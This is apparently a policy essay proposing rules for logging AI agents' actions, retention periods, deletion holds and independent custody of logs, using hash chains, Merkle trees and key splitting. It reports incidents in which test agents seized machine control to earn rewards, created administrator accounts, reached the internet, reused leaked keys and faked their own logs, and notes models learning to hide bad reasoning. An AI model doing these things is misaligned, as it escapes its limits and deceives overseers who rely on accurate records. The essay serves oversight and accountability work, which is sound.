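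Each action needs a time in UTC, accurate to a second, and a sequence number. The number gives the order of actions within the same second, and a jump from 412 to 415 shows that two entries are missing. The logging system should also write a short "heartbeat" entry every minute while a container is running, so that a reader can tell an idle agent from a broken log. One of OpenAI's agents had the same idea and posted regular heartbeats to the message board so that other agents could see exactly when a reset had stopped the heartbeats.

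### How long to keep logs

Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep full logs for a default period and extend it if an incident needs investigation. They suggest a longer period where incidents are more likely or could do more harm, such as when agents make purchases through a user's accounts, help with financial decisions, or read material about weapons. They give as a model Anthropic's 2025 policy of keeping inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if the company had detected a violation of its usage rules.

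Thirty days is too short a retention period for test logs. Anthropic's fourth incident came to light about seven months after it happened, so even the EU's six-month minimum would have let the company delete the evidence before then.

Old training logs can be just as useful. After the attack, OpenAI reviewed records from millions of past runs and found that one of the main model's training runs had increasingly rewarded it for probing systems it wasn't supposed to touch. In one exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site didn't allow this. The agent gave itself full control of the machine, changed the time and earned a reward. If OpenAI had deleted its training logs every month, it would have had far less evidence of where the behaviour came from.

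Two years seems a reasonable minimum for keeping logs of training and testing. It allows for a delay like Anthropic's and gives a yearly auditor time to examine the whole previous year. Developers could keep a brief index of runs for five years, which is how long the AI Office has to impose penalties under its new powers over AI systems. The index would show only each run's date, model version, purpose and any alerts, so it would contain little private information.

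### When deletion has to stop

A retention period is of little use if it expires during an investigation. After a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines jet in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder recorded over the accident because it held only two hours of audio and nobody switched it off in time. An AI developer's automatic deletion can erase logs of an incident in the same way.

A deletion hold suspends that schedule. It should start automatically when any of these things happens:

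- an AI system reaches a network, account or file outside its permitted limits;
- a security alert leads back to an AI agent, even if staff think it is harmless;
- an employee, user or outside organisation reports a possible incident;
- an authority orders one.

The hold should cover the model version, the test or training run, and any shared services the agents used. It should reach back 90 days before the earliest known sign. At OpenAI, a 90-day hold counted back from the alert on 27 June would have reached 29 March and included the agents' first known write to Artifactory. A 30-day hold would have reached only 28 May, two days after agents first used Artifactory to get onto the internet.

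Evidence holds can conflict with containment. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created and began wiping and rebuilding the affected machines. It had to act quickly, but wiping a machine destroys evidence. Responders should disconnect a machine and copy its disk before wiping it, much as OpenAI preserved Artifactory's storage on 5 July.

If the developer finds that no incident took place, it could end the hold after 90 days with a written explanation. Otherwise the hold should last until the investigator releases it.

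In July 2026, the new Article 75a gave the AI Office the power to order a company to retain any data needed to check compliance with the Act. The power covers most AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, and those that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. But the AI Office has to know about a problem before it can send an order, and by then logs kept for only 30 days may have been deleted. The dispute over the Act's research exemption could also prevent the AI Office from using the power for a company's internal test.

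### Storing logs is cheap, but reading them is not

If OpenAI's 1,300 transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, at about 4 bytes per token, they would take up about 26 gigabytes and fit on a memory card.

Even a whole company's logs would be manageable to store. Anthropic's second search for incidents covered about 481 million transcripts. Most were probably much shorter than OpenAI's, but even at 5 million tokens each, they would take up 9.6 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Storing them would cost about $2.3 million a year at $20 per terabyte a month, a typical list price for cloud storage. A company whose customers used 10 trillion tokens a day would need about 7.3 petabytes to keep six months of text, which would cost about $1.8 million a year.

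Careless log design could make these figures much larger. An agent's software usually resends the whole recent history to the model at every step. If each step adds 1,000 tokens of new text and resends 100,000, a log that saves every request in full will be about a hundred times larger than one that saves new text once and refers back to it. Images, video and full copies of network traffic take far more space than text, so a developer could keep those for a shorter time unless a hold applies.

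Reading the logs costs far more than storing them. Wijk's team used roughly $300 in computing credits per transcript, though that covered many searches and other analysis. At the price above, storing one of those transcripts for a year costs about half a cent. The ExploitGym experiments involved tens of thousands of agents. Reading 30,000 transcripts as intensively would cost about $9 million, and storing them for a year would cost about $150. It therefore makes sense to keep nearly all the text and read only a sample until something goes wrong. A common format and a good index would help an investigator more than any saving on disk space.

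### Privacy

People tell chatbots about their health, their work and their marriages, and logs of those conversations can harm them if the logs leak or someone uses them for another purpose. European data protection law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than they need it. A legal duty to keep logs can justify holding them for a fixed period, even if a user asks for deletion, but a developer can't keep everything indefinitely in case it proves useful. A logging law should therefore state how long developers must keep logs and for what purpose.

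A broad hold on deleting data can affect many people outside the dispute. In May 2025 a New York judge ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. Newspapers suing OpenAI over copyright wanted the conversations as evidence. The order applied to new conversations until that September. A hold after an AI incident should cover the model and runs involved, and include customers' conversations only if they may have been part of the incident.

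Some customers, such as hospitals and law firms, pay for a service that stores nothing. Ezell and colleagues accept that this may rule out a full investigation, and suggest limiting who qualifies for the service. Another option is to let the customer keep the logs on its own servers for the required period. That protects confidentiality and still leaves a record, though an investigator then depends on the customer as well as the developer.

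These concerns are weakest for internal hacking tests, where logs are needed most, because the tests have invented targets and no customers. The logs might still contain personal data if an agent breaks out and steals some, as happened at Hugging Face, but developers should keep the logs and protect them.

### Security, secrecy and evasion

Detailed logs of an attack are dangerous because they can contain working exploits and passwords. In the OpenAI incident, agents running on a different model found signing keys and forging code on 19 July that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. This material didn't come from OpenAI's logs, but a badly protected log could have given the agents the same help. Developers should encrypt incident logs, replace any password that appears in them, and keep them where no agent can read them unless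 its job is to analyse them.

Developers will also worry about trade secrets, since transcripts show how a model reasons and how the company tests it, but a duty to keep logs wouldn't require developers to publish them. The more serious worry is that lawyers in an unrelated case could demand the logs, which would give a developer a reason to keep as few as the law allows. A legislature could reduce this risk by restricting what others can do with logs that exist only because the safety rule requires them. The European Union has a partial precedent, since the AI Office may use the information it collects under Article 75a only to enforce the AI Act.

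Small firms struggle more with the paperwork for logs than with storing them. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, lists proof of log retention among the evidence that smaller companies are likely to lack. A firm that builds on another developer's model could pay that developer to keep the logs and certify that they exist. But exempting firms by size alone would be unsafe, because a company with twenty employees can run an agent capable of hacking into a hospital's systems.

 

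A developer might also respond by moving risky work to places that the rule doesn't cover, such as a contractor's servers or a subsidiary abroad. Requiring the developer to log its model wherever it runs would prevent most of this. Auditors can check the logs against computing bills. If a developer paid for a million hours of chip time and its logs account for 950,000, it should be able to explain the other 50,000.

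Agents can also leave the logged environment. In July some of them ran code on another company's cloud workspace, which OpenAI's logs didn't cover. A record of every connection leaving the test environment would at least show investigators where to look next.

Logging can also backfire if developers use the logs to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Ezell and colleagues cite experiments in which models trained under strong pressure of this kind learned to hide their bad behaviour. Developers should therefore be very cautious about training models on whether their logged reasoning looks innocent, because doing so could make the most informative part of the log unreliable.

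### A minimum standard

The periods below are judgments, not experimental results. They are longer for systems that could do more harm and shorter for systems whose logs contain more private information.

| Use of the AI system | What to log | Default period |
|---|---|---|
| Chat without tools | Inputs, outputs, times and model version | 30 days, then only times and versions for a year |
| Agents working for customers | The same, plus written reasoning, actions, results and permissions | Six months, or a year if the agent handles money, accounts or dangerous material |
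| Training, testing and internal use of frontier models with tools | All five kinds of record | Two years |
| Tests of dangerous abilities, or with safeguards off | All five, plus machine and network logs made outside the test environment, and a working copy of the model | Two years, with proof of the logs' contents lodged outside the company from the first day |

Chat logs have the shortest retention period because they reveal the most about users, who can often keep their own copies, and because a chatbot without tools can't act on other systems. Logs from customers' agents are kept for six months because those agents can do more damage, and because six months is the minimum Europe has already set for high-risk systems. Tests with safeguards off need the extra machine and network logs because an agent that breaks out of the test environment may be able to falsify anything recorded inside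 it. The outside proof described in the next section also protects the logs from tampering by the developer.

Deletion holds and a duty to test the logging system should apply to all four rows. For example, a developer could run a harmless agent every month, reset its container halfway through, and check that the log is still complete.

A legislature that can't agree on every row of the table should start with the bottom two. They cover the kind of work in which the 2026 breaches happened, apply to only a few companies, and involve less of users' private information than the other rows.

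## Keeping records with an independent custodian

A developer that holds the only copy of its logs can alter them after an incident, even if it followed every logging rule. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers retain their logs and show them to investigators on request, but this leaves the logs under the developer's control until the request arrives. Under independent custody, an outside body already holds either the logs or enough information about them to expose a later change.

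### Fingerprints, sealed copies and live copies

A developer could deposit three things with a custodian. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a log, and it no longer matches the log if anyone alters it. A sealed copy is the whole log, encrypted so that the custodian can't read it until an incident justifies opening it. A live copy is a readable log that reaches the custodian while the agent is still running.

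The table uses the previous section's cost estimates for 30,000 long transcripts.

| Deposit | What an investigator can establish | Rough yearly cost, before staff | What a thief would get from the custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprints | Whether a log has changed since the deposit, and whether a deposited log is now missing | Almost nothing | The number and times of the deposits |
| Sealed copies | The same, plus what the log contained if the developer has deleted it | $150 for storage | Files that are useless without the keys |
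| Live copies | The same, and the custodian can raise an alarm during the incident | $150 for storage, and up to $9 million to read everything closely | Everything, including working exploits and passwords |

Fingerprints are so easy to make and reveal so little that developers could deposit them for every log they have to keep. Sealed copies make sense for training runs and tests of frontier models, where the 2026 breaches happened. Live copies are harder to justify because their main extra benefit is an early alarm, and the developer's own monitoring can provide most of that without a second readable copy of dangerous material.

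### How a fingerprint exposes a changed entry

Computer scientists call these fingerprints hashes. A hash function turns a file of any length into a code of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 function produces a code of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same code, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the file.

A chain of hashes protects the order of a log as well as its contents, because each new hash, or fingerprint, depends on the previous one. In a toy version, a log records how many files an agent copied in each of four steps. Each fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of the new entry and 7 times the previous fingerprint. The developer deposits the final fingerprint, 244, with a custodian. After an incident, someone at the company changes the third entry from 840 files to 8. An investigator who recalculates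 the chain from the altered log gets 420 instead of 244, which shows that the log was changed.

| Step | Original entry | Fingerprint | Altered log | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 012 | 12 | 012 |
| 2 | 5 | 089 | 5 | 089 |
| 3 | 840 | 463 | 8 | 631 |
| 4 | 3 | 244 | 3 | 420 |

An investigator who repeats the calculation on the altered log gets 420 and knows that something has changed. But the forger can defeat this toy rule by also changing the last entry from 3 to 827, which makes the final fingerprint 244 again. SHA-256 prevents this because the best known way to find a matching forgery is to try about 10⁷⁷ alternatives.

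To check one entry in a chain, an investigator needs all the entries after it. A Merkle tree, which Ralph Merkle invented in 1979, removes that need by combining fingerprints in pairs. With the same toy rule, entries 1 and 2 combine into 089 (7 × 12 + 5), and entries 3 and 4 combine into 883 (the last three digits of 7 × 840 + 3). Those two results combine into the root, 506, which the developer deposits. If the third entry changes from 840 to 8, the root becomes 682.

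If the developer wants to show an investigator only the third entry, it hands over that entry, the fingerprint of the fourth, and the combined fingerprint of the first two. From these the investigator can calculate the root and confirm that it is 506. In this toy example each entry is its own fingerprint, but a real tree uses a hash, so the fourth entry would stay secret. To prove that one transcript was in a deposit of 481 million, the number in Anthropic's second search, the developer would need to supply only 29 fingerprints, which would take up less than a kilobyte.

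Someone could uncover a very short entry by hashing guesses such as "yes" and "no" and seeing which hash matches. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing prevents this.

A dishonest custodian could also help a developer replace an old fingerprint with a new one. Publishing the root guards against that. In 1995 the timestamping company Surety began printing a fingerprint of its records in the classified pages of The New York Times, where neither the company nor its customers could change it.

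Public logs built as Merkle trees have already exposed an incomplete account of an incident. Browsers rely on certificates to confirm that a website is genuine, and these logs list the certificates that companies have issued. In 2015 the security company Symantec admitted to issuing 23 test certificates without the domain owners' knowledge. Google said it found several more after a few minutes with the logs. Symantec searched again and found another 164, plus 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

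### What fingerprints can't prove

Fingerprints can prove that a log hasn't changed since the deposit, but not that the developer recorded everything or that an entry was true when the system wrote it. OpenAI's agents faked parts of their logs while they were working, so a custodian would have received valid fingerprints of false entries. A second record made outside the agent's environment, as described in "What developers should be required to log", is a better defence against this.

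A developer that deposits a root once a day has up to a day to rewrite an embarrassing entry before the deposit. Depositing a new root every minute would reduce that to at most a minute, and a year of these roots would take up only 17 megabytes.

The fingerprint proves that the log once existed, which is often the fact in dispute, though it can't restore a log the developer has deleted. If an outside body had held a fingerprint of Tesla's crash snapshot with the car's identifier, Tesla could not have maintained for over a year that it had no snapshot. Fingerprints also make investigators more likely to notice that a record was destroyed. In the illustrative case, raising that likelihood from 10% to 75% would cut the minimum penalty needed to deter destruction from 300 to 40.

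Developers might respond by keeping a run out of the system. To prevent this, the software that starts a test could be built to start each run only after the custodian has issued a receipt with the run's number. An engineer could bypass that software, but she would have to do so before knowing whether the run would go wrong.

### Proving which model produced an output

A log can record the wrong model even if no one has altered it. Wijk's team first needed to find out which models had taken part in the attack, and had to rely on OpenAI's records to do so. An investigator who re-runs an incident also needs to know that the developer has supplied the version involved. The simplest safeguard is for the developer to deposit a hash of each model's weights with the custodian when the model first gets access to tools. Investigators can then check whether a copy supplied later matches the hash.

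That works only if the investigator can get the weights. Provable inference lets the developer keep them secret. The developer first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them, and later supplies a mathematical proof that the model with those weights produced a particular output. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Rinberg, Allain et al., Anthropic, 2026) presents a prototype called FlashProve and suggests that such proofs could one day help verify whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development.

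Proofs of this kind recently looked impractical. As of February, checking a language model with them was still thousands of times slower than running it, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026). In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) puts FlashProve's overhead at about 72 times the normal computation, or 94 times under the heaviest load. Its developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Preparing the commitment, which covers about 16 million requests, took 39 minutes. A proof for a request of 1,024 tokens was nearly 19 megabytes, over 4,000 times the size of the text, and took about 17 seconds to check.

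At 72 times the cost, no developer will prove everything its models write, but an investigator would need proofs only for disputed passages. One graphics processor can prove about 110 tokens per second, so a transcript of 5 million tokens would take nearly 13 hours, and probably longer because each token in a long transcript takes more work. The developer would also need to have kept the exact inputs and be able to reproduce the original output from them, which ordinary AI software doesn't guarantee.

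The FlashProve prototype isn't ready to settle a legal dispute. Pogorelec reports that the team won't promise that its paper, formally checked protocol and running code match.

Investigators can use cheaper methods if they accept less certainty:

- **Activation fingerprints.** Activation-DiFR compresses some of the model's internal numbers into a short code, which a checker compares with a trusted copy of the model. A summary from MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, says that two output tokens are enough for it to detect, almost perfectly, that a provider has switched to a lower-precision version.
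- **Natural signatures.** The probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words lie on a high-dimensional ellipse specific to that model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* shows that outsiders can use this to identify the model, and that faking it is practically infeasible without the model's parameters. The log has to include the probabilities, though, because the text alone isn't enough.
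- **Confidential computing.** Some chips can certify which software they are running. *AViD Workshop 2026* describes this as a practical way to show that nobody has tampered with the code. It requires trust in the chip's maker.

These methods would also help against a company changing a model's behaviour while it runs, perhaps only for members of one political party. Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity* warns that outsiders would find such tampering very hard to detect. If the company changed the model's internal calculations, the output would no longer match the committed model. If the company added hidden instructions to the prompt, the proof would reveal them only if the proof covered the whole prompt.

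None of the methods shows that the agent's tools did what the log claims, or why the model chose to use them.

### Flight recorders

American air accident investigation has the strictest custody rule of the precedents here. After an accident, an airline must send the flight recorders straight to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in Washington without accessing their contents "by any means", according to AIN's *NTSB Strips American Airlines of Party Status in Overrun Investigation* (2011).

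American Airlines broke this rule in December 2010, after one of its Boeing 757s ran about 730 feet past the end of a runway in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Nobody was hurt. The airline flew the recorders to its base in Tulsa, where technicians downloaded the flight data but left the cockpit voice recorder alone. According to FlightGlobal, the airline said this was part of its normal safety investigation. NTSB investigators found that nothing was missing or altered, but the board still removed American from the investigation.

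The board was right to enforce the rule even though the data were intact. If a company could read the data first and face consequences only if investigators found a change, every inquiry would start with an argument about whether the investigators had looked hard enough. NTSB's *Runway Overrun, American Airlines Flight 2253* lists among the causes a manufacturing defect that kept the speedbrakes from deploying automatically and the captain's failure to notice this and extend them by hand. American also had a stake in the findings, because an airline would prefer attention to fall on the defect rather than on its captain's error.

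The board said the practice had worked without complication for more than 40 years, in a statement that FlightSource reposted. It helps that a recorder is sealed and that the airline can keep flying without its contents. An AI developer has to read its logs immediately to find out whether an agent is still loose, so the equivalent rule is to deposit the logs' fingerprints with a custodian first, after which the developer can study its own copy freely. The NTSB's penalty of excluding a party from the investigation would also work poorly for AI, because investigators would lose the people who understand the system.

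### Outside access to brokers' records

For years, American securities regulators required brokers that kept electronic records to store them in a form that nobody could overwrite or erase. Each of these brokers also had to appoint a third party who could access the records without holding a copy, and who promised to download them for regulators if the broker failed to.

In 2021 the SEC proposed replacing the third party with a senior officer of the broker. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) sets out the arguments. Critics had called the requirement outdated and said that giving an outsider access "needlessly exposes firms to data leakage and cybersecurity threats". NCC Group, a security company, replied that independent access gives brokers a clear incentive to cooperate from the start. 17a-4, LLC, which had a commercial interest because it sold the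 service, said the real value came from regular meetings where a client's compliance and technology staff reviewed how they kept records.

The SEC compromised by letting brokers choose, since 2023, between an unaffiliated third party and one of their own executives. Brokers can also use an ordinary system that allows changes, as long as the original record can be recreated from an audit trail.

This compromise is riskier for AI. Every trade has a counterparty that keeps its own records, so if a broker alters its books, they will probably conflict with the counterparty's. When an AI agent misbehaves inside its developer's data centre, there may be no outside party with its own records, and an executive of the developer can't fill that role.

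A smaller part of the 2022 change would suit AI well. Cloud companies had said they couldn't promise to hand over brokers' records because, as the SEC's *Statement on Amended Recordkeeping Requirements* explains, the brokers retain control of them. The SEC therefore let the companies promise instead to help regulators get access and not to obstruct them. An AI regulator could require the same promise from every company that hosts a developer's logs.

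The securities rules also show that a custodian can't preserve records it never receives. Since 2021 the SEC has imposed more than $2 billion in penalties on firms whose staff discussed business by text message and on WhatsApp, where nobody was archiving the conversations.

### Emissions monitors and the treatment of gaps

Large American coal-fired power stations have had to measure the sulphur dioxide in their chimneys continuously since the mid-1990s. They send hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency, which uses them to calculate how many pollution permits each plant must surrender. Compliance has been nearly complete and emissions have fallen steeply. The limit on total emissions and the trade in permits account for much of this, but the permits would have little effect without reliable measurements.

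The agency's treatment of missing data is worth copying. If a monitor that usually works fails for a few hours, the plant reports an average of the readings before and after the gap. The longer the gap and the less reliable the monitor, the higher the figure the plant has to use. Once the monitor is working less than 80% of the time, the plant must assume the highest concentration it could emit. This is an adverse inference set by a published formula, so gaps cost the plant money without anyone having to prove that it caused them deliberately. An AI rule could similarly treat a short break in deposits as routine and count a long one as an incident until the developer shows otherwise.

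Evidence from China shows that automatic monitoring can make records more accurate but can also fail. Greenstone, He and colleagues (2022) studied the switch to automatic air quality stations in Chinese cities, which made it harder for local officials to tamper with readings. Reported levels of coarse particles immediately rose by 35% and stayed higher, so the earlier figures had probably been far too low. But Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018) compared readings from monitors in the chimneys of Chinese coal plants with satellite data after emission limits became stricter. Where the limits were toughest, the monitors showed large reductions that the satellite data didn't confirm. A plant that maintains its own monitor can still influence the readings, and a developer that runs its own logging software can similarly influence its logs.

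### The Danish tax experiment

The best evidence that outside records change behaviour comes from Danish taxpayers. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied a representative sample of over 40,000 tax filers. The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, it sent letters threatening audits to randomly chosen people in both groups.

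The audits found an evasion rate of about 0.3% on income that an employer, bank or other third party had already reported to the authority, and roughly 40% on income that only the taxpayer reported. Previous audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income but had no clear effect on third-party-reported income, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

The random audits and letters provide good evidence about enforcement, but third-party reporting was not randomly assigned, and self-employed people may differ from employees in other ways. However, whether a third party had reported the income predicted evasion much better than the taxpayer's personal characteristics did, and people who had both kinds of income tended to cheat on the self-reported kind. Danes may therefore comply more because they are unable to cheat than because they are honest.

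This evidence doesn't transfer directly to a custodian that receives its logs from the developer. A Danish employer reports wages from its own payroll, whereas such a custodian holds the developer's own account as it stood when deposited. Cloud hosts, payment companies and the owners of systems that agents connect to are closer to the Danish employer. A regulator that wants results like Denmark's should therefore collect some records directly from them, such as a cloud host's daily counts of the machines that ran and their outgoing connections. An investigator could use those figures to expose a missing run that the developer never fingerprinted.

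### A custodian is an attractive target

The SEC's critics raised a valid concern about security. Attackers already target evaluators with access to AI companies, as METR (2026) disclosed in August after two incidents of its own.

In March an attacker found an app that a METR researcher had put online with an AI system's help. A flaw had silently disabled the app's login page. The attacker asked an agent running on the app to reveal its access key, then used up about $600,000 of free credits over three weeks. METR took so long to notice partly because it often runs very large experiments, and partly because the credits were free, so there was no unusual bill to alert it.

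In May a group of hackers searched METR's public systems for weaknesses, apparently seeking money and perhaps access to frontier models. At about the same time, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but someone had mistakenly included material from sensitive models. An independent researcher found the flaw and reported it. The hackers had probed the same entry point, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or read any private data.

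One incident began with an employee's side project and the other with a file in the wrong place. Neither required a sophisticated attack, and a custodian could fail in the same ways. METR has since separated its public systems from its internal ones, hired a security lead and increased its logging. A custodian should take these steps from the start, and should also store records in a form it cannot read.

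With a method that Adi Shamir published in 1979, a developer can split the key to its encrypted files among five holders so that any three can open a file but any two learn nothing about the key. Suppose each holder has a 5% chance per year of losing control of its share to an attacker, independently of the others. The chance that an attacker gets at least three shares in a year is then about 0.1%, compared with 5% if a single holder kept the whole key. The archive also still opens if two holders lose their shares or refuse to cooperate. The attacks may not be independent, because one flaw in common software could expose several holders at once, so the holders should use different systems.

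A custodian can't tell whether an encrypted deposit contains a real log or nonsense, so the holders should open a few deposits at random every quarter to check. If a tenth of the deposits were worthless, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time.

### Lawsuits, capture and personal data

A custodian with readable logs would soon receive demands for them from people suing the developer, and perhaps from police forces and intelligence agencies. It would have less reason than the developer to resist, and would know less about what was sensitive. A custodian that holds only fingerprints has almost nothing to hand over, but if it holds readable logs, the law should treat them as the developer's property and require everyone except the incident investigator to request them from the developer. The law should also protect the custodian from being sued for opening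 the archive in good faith.

A custodian is less vulnerable to capture than an auditor because it makes few judgments that a developer could influence. It could still overlook late deposits or warn the developer about a random check, but publishing the roots and a list of missed deposits would make this hard to hide.

Copying millions of customers' private chats to another organisation would double the number of places they could leak from, with little benefit to most investigations. The developer should deposit only fingerprints of these chats, computed with the random number added to each entry. When the retention period ends, the developer deletes the conversation and the random number, and the remaining fingerprint can't in practice be linked to anyone. The keyholders can make sealed copies of internal tests permanently unreadable by destroying their shares of the key when the period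 ends.

### Who should hold the archive, and who should pay

Each obvious candidate has a weakness:

- A regulator would have legal authority, but developers would worry that it might browse their records for unrelated violations.
- Cloud companies can store the data most easily. But some of them want the developer's business or own part of it, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic.
- METR and similar groups understand the material, but a group that investigates incidents shouldn't also control the evidence that others would use to check its findings.
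- Commercial archiving firms know how to keep records for regulators, but have little experience of defending them against the kind of attacker that wants frontier AI.

These weaknesses matter less if the body that stores the files can't open them. An archiving firm or a cloud company with no stake in the developer could store encrypted copies, while the regulator, a court, the developer, a public standards laboratory and an independent evaluator each held one share of the key. Any three shares would open the files, so the developer and its closest ally couldn't block access, and the regulator would need two other holders to agree.

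Staff would cost far more than storage. A team of ten at $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year, or $400,000 for each of five leading developers. The levy proposed earlier for auditors could cover this too. Developers shouldn't choose the custodian or pay it directly, for the reasons the Gujarat experiment showed.

### What should open the archive

Under the old securities rule, the third party supplied a record only when a broker had failed to produce it after reasonable notice. An AI investigator could likewise ask the developer first and turn to the archive only if the developer didn't produce the record within, for example, five days, or if the record didn't match its fingerprint. Most investigations would then never need the archive, and the developer would have good reason to answer promptly.

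Waiting would be dangerous if an agent is still active outside its limits or the developer may be destroying evidence. In those cases, three keyholders should be able to open the relevant files within hours and explain their decision to a judge afterwards. A competitor's accusation or a news report shouldn't be enough by itself to justify opening them this way.

The keyholders should open only the records for named runs and dates, and the investigator should have to ask again to see more. They should tell the developer what they opened, unless a judge agrees to a delay, and publish the number of openings every year.

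The archive should also open to investigators if the developer goes out of business. The SEC requires cloud companies to help a court-appointed trustee reach a failed broker's records. A bankrupt AI company might have nobody left to answer an investigator's questions while copies of its model are still running on customers' computers.
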